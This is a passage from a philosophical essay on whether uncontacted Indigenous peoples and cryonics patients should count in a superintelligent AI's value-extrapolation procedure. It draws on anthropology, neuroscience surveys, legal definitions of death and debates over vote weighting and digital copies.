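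Isolation is good evidence that a people has refused something, but it is less clear what it has refused. Days after the 2004 tsunami, a Sentinelese man on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean aimed an arrow at an Indian helicopter that had come to look for survivors. The Sentinelese killed a missionary in 2018. But they have sometimes accepted coconuts from visitors, so they may object more to visitors than to the goods visitors bring.

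Walker and colleagues, who favour well-organised contact with groups that aren't growing, report that everyone they interviewed after contact said much the same thing, that people had stayed away mainly because they feared extermination and slavery, and that they wanted steel tools and new ideas. Survival, which opposes all contact initiated by outsiders, quotes Wamaxuá Awá, who was first contacted in 2009, as saying he would tell people still in the forest that there is nothing for them outside. Each side is presumably more likely to remember testimony that supports its position.

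Both accounts could be true. A woman who stays indoors because a gunman is in the street has refused to go out, and anyone who drags her out wrongs her, but she might choose to go out once he has gone.

### What Fred would learn

An isolated people's refusal of contact looks a little like Fred's request for box A. Fred asked for that box only because he thought the diamond was in it, and an isolated people may ask to be left alone only because it thinks outsiders are deadly. Unlike Fred, isolated peoples have mostly been right. A superintelligent AI could remove the danger by curing measles and stopping the loggers, but it would then have to work out what these peoples would want once their fears were out of date.

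Yudkowsky wouldn't let a person overrule a friend in this way, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering in other people's lives to help them. Missionaries have usually believed they were acting for other people's good. An AI might be more reliable, but it would have to model years of schooling to work out what Fred would think about superintelligence.

Fred would lose some of his beliefs through that schooling. Yudkowsky mentions in passing that Fred hopes to become a "celestial being of pure energy" and would later realise that this part of the Islets' worldview was a myth. In the essay this is a joke about one man. Among a real people, an education in physics might remove the beliefs that explain where the dead are, which animals to spare and why the young should listen to the old. Someone who had learned everything the procedure requires might be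 thoughtful and decent, but it is doubtful that he could still speak for people whose way of life depends on not knowing it.

There is still a good case for extrapolating Fred's wishes. He goes to school only in the AI's model, so the real Fred stays in the forest with his beliefs intact. Extrapolation might be the only form of consultation that doesn't require contact. A people that drives off missionaries hasn't agreed that its wishes should be ignored when others decide the future of its forest. The Ecuadorian case shows how convenient it would be for a government to assume otherwise, because it could then treat people's silence as a reason to ignore them.

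Leaving Fred out also wouldn't protect him from other people's extrapolated opinions. Yudkowsky suggests that our descendants may come to see some ordinary practice of ours as a crime against humanity, as we now see slavery. One possibility he gives is "not knowing the basic laws of physics". If eight billion extrapolated people decided that nobody should have to live without this knowledge, they might send teachers to every uncontacted people on Earth. Since Fred would have no say in the procedure, he would depend on someone who did to object.

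One argument against counting uncontacted peoples is that an AI would have little evidence of their values. It could study a city-dweller's letters, purchases and perhaps brain, but scanning Fred's brain would presumably require contact, and the UN guidelines allow monitoring only by methods that avoid it. An AI could learn from satellite pictures how much land his people had cleared, but little about what they thought of their neighbours. Even with perfect evidence, it would have to make a partly arbitrary choice among different possible versions of Fred.

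Another difficulty is CEV's condition that we "had grown up farther together". If the AI models Fred growing up together with everyone else, it simulates the contact his people have refused, with him as one islander among 800,000 strangers. If it models him growing up only among his own people, they might never form a view about superintelligence.

Extrapolating each person's wishes separately can also miss what they want as a group. Suppose 25 members of a people of 50 would rather leave if they knew about hospitals and schools. Walker and colleagues estimate that a population needs around 30 to 50 members to have reasonable prospects of survival. If the 25 left, the others might have to leave too, or be the last speakers of their language. Some of the 25 might want to stay if they knew this. An AI that asked each person only whether they would like to go, and not whether they would like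 their people to continue, could end a people that almost all its members wanted to keep.

The philosopher Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) suggests a partial solution. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. In the same way, an AI could ask the educated Fred what he wants for the Fred who is still in the forest, rather than what he wants for himself. He might love physics and still think that nobody should go in and teach it to his mother. He might also want someone to keep measles away from her, which an AI could perhaps do without her finding out.

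This works best for questions about Fred's own people. If the educated Fred were asked how the rest of humanity should live for the next million years, his answer would be the opinion of someone the AI had largely made up, and there seems to be little reason to give it much weight.

### Who could speak for them

A government agency is the most obvious representative. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, has an established method for confirming that a group exists from the traces it leaves, and some of its agents have spent decades keeping intruders out. But a people can't rely on an agency that answers to a government, because governments often want the land and can deny that the people exists. Survival says that officials under President Bolsonaro conspired to hide evidence of uncontacted people in one territory so that ranchers could use it. In 2007 Peru's president, Alan García,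 claimed that environmentalists had invented uncontacted Amazonians.

Neighbouring Indigenous peoples usually know much more about uncontacted groups than outsiders do. Some are relatives, so a few uncontacted groups do have family who could take offence on their behalf. In April 2025 Penti Baihua, a Waorani man from Ecuador, responded to an American missionary who was trying to reach the Taromenane. She had interpreted some spears they left behind as thanks for her gifts. He told Survival that his people never left spears as an invitation, and that they had other signs for that, which he wouldn't describe in case she used them. Satellite images could not have supplied that information, and an AI might have made the same mistake as the missionary.

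Neighbours of uncontacted peoples have also risked their lives to protect them. Guajajara people in the Brazilian territory of Arariboia patrol the forest, partly to protect the uncontacted Awá who share it. They have closed 70 of the 72 illegal logging roads that were there when they began, and attackers have killed six patrol members.

But neighbours have their own interests, and sometimes old quarrels. Waorani families received the two kidnapped sisters. The only group Walker and colleagues found to be large and growing lives between two contacted peoples who fear its raids and want outsiders to contact it. Deciding which neighbours should speak can also be hard. Waorani communities, including Baihua's village of Bameno, asked repeatedly from 2008 to join the Ecuadorian case with their own lawyer, but the Commission never admitted them, though it did admit the national confederation.

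An AI that extrapolated an isolated people's values from a distance would at least have no land to gain, and it could draw on what neighbours know. Nobody could check the result, though. A client can complain when a lawyer misrepresents them, but an isolated people would never hear what values the AI had attributed to them.

A standing right to be left alone requires far less guesswork. It can attach to a place rather than to named individuals, as in Ecuador's 1999 decree, which covered the Tagaeri, the Taromenane and any others who remained without contact. It could therefore protect a group that no one has discovered yet. Somebody still has to enforce the right, and enforcement can fail badly, as it has in Ecuador's zone. A value-setting procedure should probably treat the right as fixed, using neighbours' views and the AI's extrapolations to help interpret it but never to waive it.

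### One vote in 800,000

Critics quoted in PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* say that governments treat uncontacted peoples as politically marginal partly because they don't vote. Votes alone would hardly help, because 10,000 people who all opposed a mine might decide the matter if everyone else were split almost evenly, but would almost never make a difference otherwise.

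Counting how strongly people feel, as well as how many they are, would help somewhat, but not enough. Suppose a project in the forest would save each of eight billion people one minute, once. That is eight billion minutes, or 800,000 for each uncontacted person, which is about a year and a half. If the AI simply added up gains and losses, it would approve the project even if it shortened every uncontacted person's life by a year. Most projects threaten only one group. For a group of 50, the time saved would come to 304 years for each member, so the AI would approve the project even if it killed them all.

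A veto avoids this because it doesn't depend on numbers. If the people of a valley can forbid outsiders to enter it, and the AI enforces the rule, they are equally safe whether they number 50 or five million.

Yudkowsky's original rules for CEV partly provide for this, since he wants objections to need less agreement than positive plans, and less still when they rule out fewer futures. "Don't mine this valley" is about as narrow as an objection can be, because it leaves humanity free to do almost anything else. It also needs very little extrapolation. Yudkowsky discounts wishes that are far from what a person has actually decided, but people who block their paths with crossed spears have already decided. An isolated people's "no" is therefore much more reliable than anything an AI could work out about what that people hopes for.

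The rules still don't guarantee a veto. Yudkowsky's example of a strong minority that might prevail is 10% of humanity, which is 80,000 times as large as this minority. The optimism he expressed on Arbital about animals doesn't apply here, because plenty of people would gain from oil and nickel. He also had second thoughts about the rules. To ensure that a people of 50 could keep its valley, builders would have to write in that guarantee themselves, and he opposes writing in rights.

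He would be right to object to a veto over everything. If every group of 50 people on Earth had one, there would be 160 million vetoes and almost nothing could be decided. A small group that enjoyed other people's misery could also demand almost anything in return for not using its veto, as in the flaw that Cederborg found. A veto that covers only a people's own land, bodies and contact with outsiders would give them much less power to threaten others. It should probably not be tradable either, or the AI might trade away the forest on behalf of extrapolated versions of the people, and the real people would lose it without warning.

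Deciding where the land ends is the hard part. Poison put in a river upstream will reach the valley, and Ecuador's zone has a ten-kilometre buffer around it for reasons of this kind. Climate change caused much further away could also ruin the forest, but a veto over it would be a veto over every country's economy. It seems reasonable to make the right absolute inside the territory and to apply something like the Court's test of precaution and proportion outside it. Some decisions would affect the people inside any boundary. If humanity abolished ageing, as Yudkowsky hopes, the AI would have to decide whether to let old people in the valley go on dying of something it could cure.

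A veto also can't give a people anything new, but an equal share can. One vote in 800,000 is useless on a question with a single answer, but an equal share has value when the thing being shared can be divided. If humanity shared out the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars equally, uncontacted peoples would get at least 125,000 of them. They have no use for stars now, but their great-grandchildren might leave the forest and find that everyone else had taken everything. The AI could hold their share in trust until then.

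Some uncontacted peoples do approach outsiders. The Txapanawa, a group of about 40 people, made contact in Brazil in 2014, probably after drug traffickers drove them from Peru. The UN guidelines say that a people's wish for isolation may change, so they must be able to give up the right to it by approaching outsiders when they choose. It is harder to say whose wishes count as the people's. A twelve-year-old girl with appendicitis might want a surgeon if she knew surgeons existed, while her parents want no strangers in the village. The right to be left alone belongs to the whole people, and in practice the adults would exercise it for her. An AI could avoid the conflict if it could treat her without anyone noticing. Otherwise, it would have to choose between saving her life and respecting her people's refusal.

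## Cryonics patients

Cryonics patients chose to depend entirely on strangers, whereas uncontacted peoples mostly want strangers to leave them alone. The patients signed contracts, paid in advance and said what they hoped for, and they now rely on other people to keep topping up the liquid nitrogen.

### Who is in storage

*Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* describes the ideal procedure, which a team begins the moment the patient's heart stops. The team restarts the circulation, cools the body to just above freezing and adds a medical antifreeze, then lowers the temperature to −196 °C for storage in liquid nitrogen. With enough antifreeze, the water in the body hardens into a glass instead of forming ice crystals that would tear the tissue apart. This process is called vitrification.

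Another method first treats the brain with aldehydes, chemicals that lock its proteins in place. This can preserve the brain's fine structure very well, but the treated tissue doesn't start working again when it warms up. A patient preserved this way would need far more repair, or might return only as a digital copy.

Some patients have only their heads preserved, on the theory that memory and personality are in the brain. Alcor, one of the largest storage organisations, charges about $200,000 for a whole body and $80,000 for a head, according to Mullock and Romanis's *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* (2023). By October 2026, 740 people were in storage worldwide, 566 of them in the United States and 109 in Russia. Igor Artyukhov of the Russian storage company KrioRus gave this count in Vesti.ru's *Россия — вторая в мире по количеству криосохраненных тел после США*.

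The law regards all 740 cryonics patients as dead. In Britain, death means irreversibly losing both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. Mullock and Romanis think a cryonics patient plainly meets this definition, because she has no brain-stem function and nobody can restore it. They acknowledge some room for debate about whether a small theoretical chance of recovery would make a difference.

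This legal status also affects the patients physically. A team can't start preserving a patient until someone has declared them dead, and every minute without blood flow damages the brain. Alcor recommends starting within a minute or two of the heart stopping, and preferably no later than 15 minutes. Requiring a declaration of death first therefore makes it more likely that patients will be beyond recovery.

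### When a person is lost

In *Information-Theoretic Death*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposes a different test, under which a person is dead only when the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could, even in principle, work out from the remains what they were. A stopped heart alone doesn't make a person dead by this test, but cremation does.

Merkle compares a cryonics patient's condition to that of a computer that has fallen from a seventh-floor window. It no longer works, but the data are still on the disk, and with enough effort somebody could repair it. He also points out that legal death doesn't always reflect a person's physical condition, since a court may declare a sailor dead while he is alive on a desert island.

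In Yudkowsky's phrase "retrievable cryonics patients (if any)", "retrievable" seems to exclude patients whose brains no longer contain the person, and "if any" seems to allow that nobody now in storage qualifies. "Retrievable" may also be a stricter condition than Merkle's test. Yudkowsky's argument from future presence covers only patients who come back, and a patient could pass Merkle's test but never return because nobody took the trouble to revive her.

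### Whether memories survive

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed neuroscientists about this. Of about 4,100 people contacted, 312 responded. Thirty-three of them had published on how the brain stores memories, and the rest were listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference.

The researchers asked whether a specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, could in theory be read from a static snapshot of a brain's structure. About 46% agreed and 32% disagreed. They also asked how likely it was that an animal's brain preserved with aldehydes and cold would hold enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

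They also asked about whole brain emulation, a digital copy that would behave just as the original did. The median estimate of the chance that someone could in theory make one from a preserved brain was 40%. It rose to 62% if scientists had also recorded the activity of that person's brain cells beforehand, but patients now in storage presumably left no such recordings.

The answers for some memories and for a complete emulation are nearly the same, which is odd because the emulation should need far more information. Perhaps many respondents treated both as the question of whether memory is a matter of structure at all. Some described their own answers as wild speculation. One of the three researchers also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, a preservation organisation, though the invitations mentioned only a survey on the neuroscience of memory.

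A bigger limitation here is that the respondents had to assume the preservation had gone perfectly. So did the 334 American doctors surveyed in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). They imagined a patient who had been preserved within minutes and whose brain biopsies showed intact structure down to the synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain still held enough to revive the patient one day. Few real patients will have been preserved this well, so the typical chance should be well below either group's figure.

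*Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment on slices of mouse brain about a third of a millimetre thick. The slices included the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The researchers vitrified them, kept them cold for up to seven days and then warmed them. Hours later, the tissue looked the same as untreated tissue under the electron microscope. FAU's *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (2026) reports that electrical signals arose spontaneously and spread normally through the networks.

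The slices could also still strengthen their connections after bursts of stimulation, a process many neuroscientists consider the basis of learning. In one pathway, the response rose to 138% of its starting level in vitrified slices and 158% in untreated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The vitrified slices showed some damage, including a weaker maximum response. German and colleagues also vitrified whole mouse brains and recovered some activity.

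So brain tissue can stop completely and start again, which was far from obvious. But a slice's ability to learn doesn't show that it kept the mouse's memories, which can't be tested in a slice. These slices also came fresh from healthy animals and were thin enough to cool at 130 °C a second. A human brain is much thicker and has usually gone without blood for some time before preservation can begin.

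### Like a coma or like death

The woman in a four-year coma, discussed earlier, seemed to belong in the base although she might never wake. A cryonics patient looks worse off, since she has no heartbeat, breathing or brain activity. But surgeons sometimes cool a patient until her heart stops and her brain shows no electrical activity, and patients routinely recover fully after half an hour in this state. If the builders ran a value-setting procedure during such an operation, hardly anyone would think they should leave the patient out.

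So stillness alone doesn't make someone dead. The surgical patient differs from the cryonics patient mainly in that doctors have revived many people from her state but no one from cryonic storage. How much this matters depends on the particular patient's condition.

Helen, an imaginary patient, died of cancer in hospital with a cryonics team waiting in the next room. The team began preserving her within two minutes, and scans show hardly any ice in her brain. If her brain is as well preserved as the mouse slices, she resembles the woman in the coma quite closely. Both have adult wishes they can't express. Today's doctors don't know how to revive Helen, but a value-setting procedure that relies on a superintelligent AI can't put much weight on that, because the AI might find a way.

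Carl died alone at home in 1974. A neighbour found him the next day, and enthusiasts froze him without modern antifreeze. Merkle thinks a few hours' delay needn't destroy a person, because researchers can still identify synapses several hours after the heart stops. A day's delay followed by ice forming in the body is much worse. Carl is probably dead by Merkle's test as well as the law's. If the AI had only his letters, his claim would be the same as Szilard's.

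Many patients will be somewhere between Helen and Carl. Suppose an AI could recover a man's character and his memories of childhood, but not his memories of the last thirty years. That would be a terrible loss, but a living man with dementia may have lost as much, and the default base includes him. It seems wrong to require more of a patient because he is cryopreserved.

The builders may be able to write "retrievable" into the rule and let the AI sort the patients. To extrapolate Helen's wishes from her brain, the AI has to find out what is in it, which is nearly the same task as finding out whether she is retrievable. If it can recover her values, loyalties and memories in detail, she is not lost in Merkle's sense, but if it finds only noise, it has nothing to extrapolate.

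Researchers now map brains by cutting them into thin slices, and an AI that did this to Helen might destroy her chance of waking up in her own body. It would need a gentler method or her permission. Philosophers also disagree about whether a digital copy of Helen would be Helen. This hardly matters for working out her wishes, because an accurate copy would want what she wants. But if the copy is somebody else, Helen never comes back, which would undermine the argument that she will be present in the future.

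### A patient whose revival depends on the result

June is as well preserved as Helen, but reviving her would be expensive and will happen only if the society wants it to. Her chance of returning is the chance that her brain holds enough information, multiplied by the chance that somebody will use it to revive her. If these are 30% and 50%, her chance of returning is 15%.

Suppose the builders leave cryonics patients out, and the resulting society has little interest in them. The chance that somebody will revive June falls to 10%, and her overall chance to 3%. The builders could cite the 3% as a reason for having excluded her. If her storage company then went bankrupt and she thawed, they would be right that she was dead, but only because they had helped to make it true.

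The dying boy whom an AI might cure raised a similar problem. For June, we can avoid it by asking whether anyone could revive her if they tried, regardless of whether anyone will. Merkle's test does this because it depends on what the brain contains, not on other people's plans.

One objection is that this makes the test too easy to pass. If reviving June took a continent's entire output for a century, she would be retrievable in principle, but nobody would revive her, and it seems strange to call her a future member of society. This is fair, but the same could be said of a living patient whose cure took as much, and she would keep her say until she died.

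Giving June a say would do little to get her revived, because the 740 patients are only about one in 11 million people. A rule that nobody may thaw a patient until the AI has examined her would do far more and cost very little. It would also leave open whether to include her. If there is a second round, June can wait for it almost as easily as Szilard can, provided somebody keeps her cold.

### Thirty-seven votes

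If the builders have to decide before anyone can examine the patients, they might weight each patient's vote by the chance of revival. At 5%, 740 patients would have 37 votes between them. They would have 189 at the doctors' 25.5% and 296 at the neuroscientists' 40%. With so few votes at stake, the choice matters mainly as a question of how to treat the patients.

The obvious objection is that a person's say shouldn't shrink as their prognosis worsens. The woman in the coma had a 10% chance of waking, but nobody proposed giving her a tenth of a vote. A man who learns that his cancer is incurable also keeps his full vote.

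The cancer patient is certainly a person now, and his poor odds concern how long he will live. Helen's odds depend partly on whether there is still a person there, and a 5% weight could express doubt about that without implying that she counts for less. If the doubt is only about whether someone will bother to revive her, the objection applies in full, and June's case shows how such a low weight could itself make revival less likely.

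But a weight of 5% is wrong for every individual patient, even when the doubt is legitimate. If 37 of the 740 patients are retrievable, each of those 37 gets a twentieth of the weight given to people outside the group, and so does each of the 703 who are dead. The total weight is correct, but most of it goes to the dead patients.

The alternatives are to include all 740 fully or leave all of them out. The choice depends on how one compares the two possible mistakes. Wrongly excluding a patient takes one share of influence from her, while wrongly including a dead person takes one share in total from everybody else. Someone who adds up influence will think these equally bad, and will leave out anyone with less than an even chance of being alive. If that chance is 5%, including a patient makes sense only if wrongly excluding her would be at least 19 times as bad as wrongly including a dead person.

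Scanlon's way of comparing individual complaints gives a different answer. A retrievable patient who is left out loses everything she could have had, while the 703 mistaken votes would reduce each living person's share by less than a ten-millionth. On this view, it seems better to give a full vote to every patient whose brain might be intact, even though most of these votes will go to people who are dead. This reasoning works only because there are so few patients. If a billion people were in storage, each with a 5% chance of being retrievable, the mistaken votes would reduce each living person's influence by about a tenth, and the builders would have to be much stricter about which patients get a vote.

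### Signing up for influence

If cryonics patients still count after the other dead have stopped counting, people have a new reason to sign up. It is a very weak reason for an individual, since $80,000, Alcor's price for preserving a head, is a lot to pay for one vote in 8.2 billion. A faction that wanted its stored members to hold a thousandth of the total vote would need about 8.2 million of them, which would cost about $656 billion at that price. Storage might become much cheaper, but a test of what is in the brain would at least prevent the faction from gaining votes by storing badly frozen heads.

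The unfairness is harder to dismiss. If two neighbours die on the same day, a year before the procedure, and only one could afford $80,000 for preservation, she may keep her say while he loses his. Some of the American doctors worried about this kind of inequality even though no votes were at stake, and one wrote that preservation should be equally available to rich and poor.

One reply is that money already keeps people in the base. A rich man with a bad heart is more likely to live until the procedure than a poor man with the same condition, and nobody would remove the rich man for that. This is true, but it doesn't help the neighbour, and it may be a better argument for offering preservation to everyone than for accepting the result.

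Wei Dai's story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* describes a way of gaining votes that takes far fewer resources. Dr Evil learns that his rivals will run CEV in a week, giving every human equal weight. He can scan his own brain, so he plans to make a trillion digital copies, which would leave everyone else with less than 1% of the total weight. He has storage for only a few hundred, but identical copies compress into almost no space. In case the AI counts identical copies as one person, he gives each copy a slightly different experience before storing it.

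Many cryonics patients may come back as digital copies, if they come back at all, and anyone who can make one copy of a patient can make a million. If each copy had a vote, whoever controlled the scanner would control the result, and the patient might not know what that person was doing in the patient's name.

Commenters on the story suggested counting only the people alive at some earlier date. One asked why that would be fair. A group that doubled in size between 1900 and 2000 also gained influence by multiplying, and it isn't obvious why its gain is legitimate and Dr Evil's isn't. A second commenter answered that Dr Evil multiplied in order to gain influence. But a rule against deliberate cheating would miss another case from the discussion, in which a scientist who has never heard of CEV copies himself a trillion times to test a trillion hypotheses. If the procedure ran while those copies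 existed, he would decide the future without intending to.

A more extreme suggestion was to extrapolate every human who could possibly exist, so that no one would gain anything by making copies. Dai replied that this requires defining a human mind precisely enough to pick out all the possible ones, and that whoever wrote the definition could get almost any result they liked.

A simpler remedy is to give each person one share and divide it among that person's copies. A trillion copies of Dr Evil would then have one share between them, as would a million copies of Helen. The rule becomes unfair only when copies have lived apart for a long time. If two copies of Helen woke up in different countries and spent fifty years there, with different friends and different politics, they would have a good case for being two people. But nobody has revived a cryonics patient yet, so a first round could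 give one share to each original person and leave the question of long-separated copies to a later round.

### Speaking for someone who left instructions

Unlike an infant, a cryonics patient usually has earlier views that a representative can consult. The representative can then use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided, based on their known values. This is more modest than extrapolation because it adds nothing to what the patient knew.

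The best-known example is JS, a 14-year-old English girl with terminal cancer who obtained a court order because she wanted cryonic preservation and her estranged father disagreed. *Cryonics in the Courtroom* reproduces her statement to the judge, in which she wrote, "I want to have this chance," and explained that she wanted to live longer and that someone might find a cure, even if it took hundreds of years.

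A representative could be almost certain from JS's statement that she would object to anyone thawing her. Like an isolated people's refusal of contact, that wish needs hardly any extrapolation. But her statement doesn't cover how the world should be run in the year 3000, and presumably most cryonics contracts don't either.

Relatives might try to say what a cryonics patient would want, but they are less reliable than people expect. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their representatives tried to predict the answers. The representatives were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed the subject with them.

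Random guesses on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. If a daughter has a 68% chance of being right on each of ten unrelated questions about her mother's wishes, she has about a 2% chance of getting all ten right. The 68% figure comes from questions about ventilators and resuscitation, which families sometimes discuss.

Shalowitz and his colleagues then tried replacing the relatives with a simple rule, which assumes that people want a life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate. In a preliminary test, the rule did about as well as next of kin. Taken literally, it also implies that most people who believe the doctors' 25.5% estimate would want cryonics. Hardly anyone signs up, so a rule that works in a hospital may fail badly on more unusual questions.

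More recent proposals start from the individual. Brian Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that doctors could train a language model on a patient's writings and past choices, and use it to predict what she would want. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a model of each person. The models predicted participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

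That result suggests that someone who gave a long interview before her death could have a far better representative than a nephew with a few letters. But the participants were answering ordinary questions about the present, and the models could be checked against their actual answers. Nobody can check a model's predictions of Helen's views on the distant future unless she is revived.

Helen has a stronger claim than the other dead because she might be revived and have to live with what her representative chose. She could also complain about those choices, which should make a representative more careful. Good records can't be what sets cryonics patients apart, because if a two-hour interview were enough for a say, anyone could record one without being cryopreserved.

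### What trustees can do now

For now, cryonics patients' representatives manage their money and storage. Alcor places a significant part of each patient's funding in its Patient Care Trusts, which pay for storage and are meant to build up capital for reviving patients and helping them settle into a new society. Trustees can invest this money, buy nitrogen and go to court to protect the fund. They can't vote for a patient or act as her guardian, because legally there is no longer a person to represent.

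In England, even a patient's own wishes about her body don't bind her executor or her family, although her will can decide who gets her house. Mullock and Romanis add that the skilled work of preservation could turn a body into property, and it is unclear who would own it. A storage organisation might then be asked to speak for a patient while also claiming to own her body.

These organisations have other conflicts of interest. One that charged for storage would want every patient to count as retrievable, including Carl, so it shouldn't judge which patients are. But the organisations' staff and members have a good reason to treat patients well, since many expect to become patients themselves. Thousands of living people have signed up, and they can insist now on a rule that will cover them later, just as parents want a rule that would still protect their children if they were orphaned.

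Cryonics organisations could also collect better evidence at almost no cost. Before a member dies, they could record an afternoon-long interview with her and ask whether she wants a say in a value-setting procedure, whether she would regard a digital copy as herself, and whether an AI may read her brain if that would destroy it. Carl's friends can only guess at his answers to these questions.
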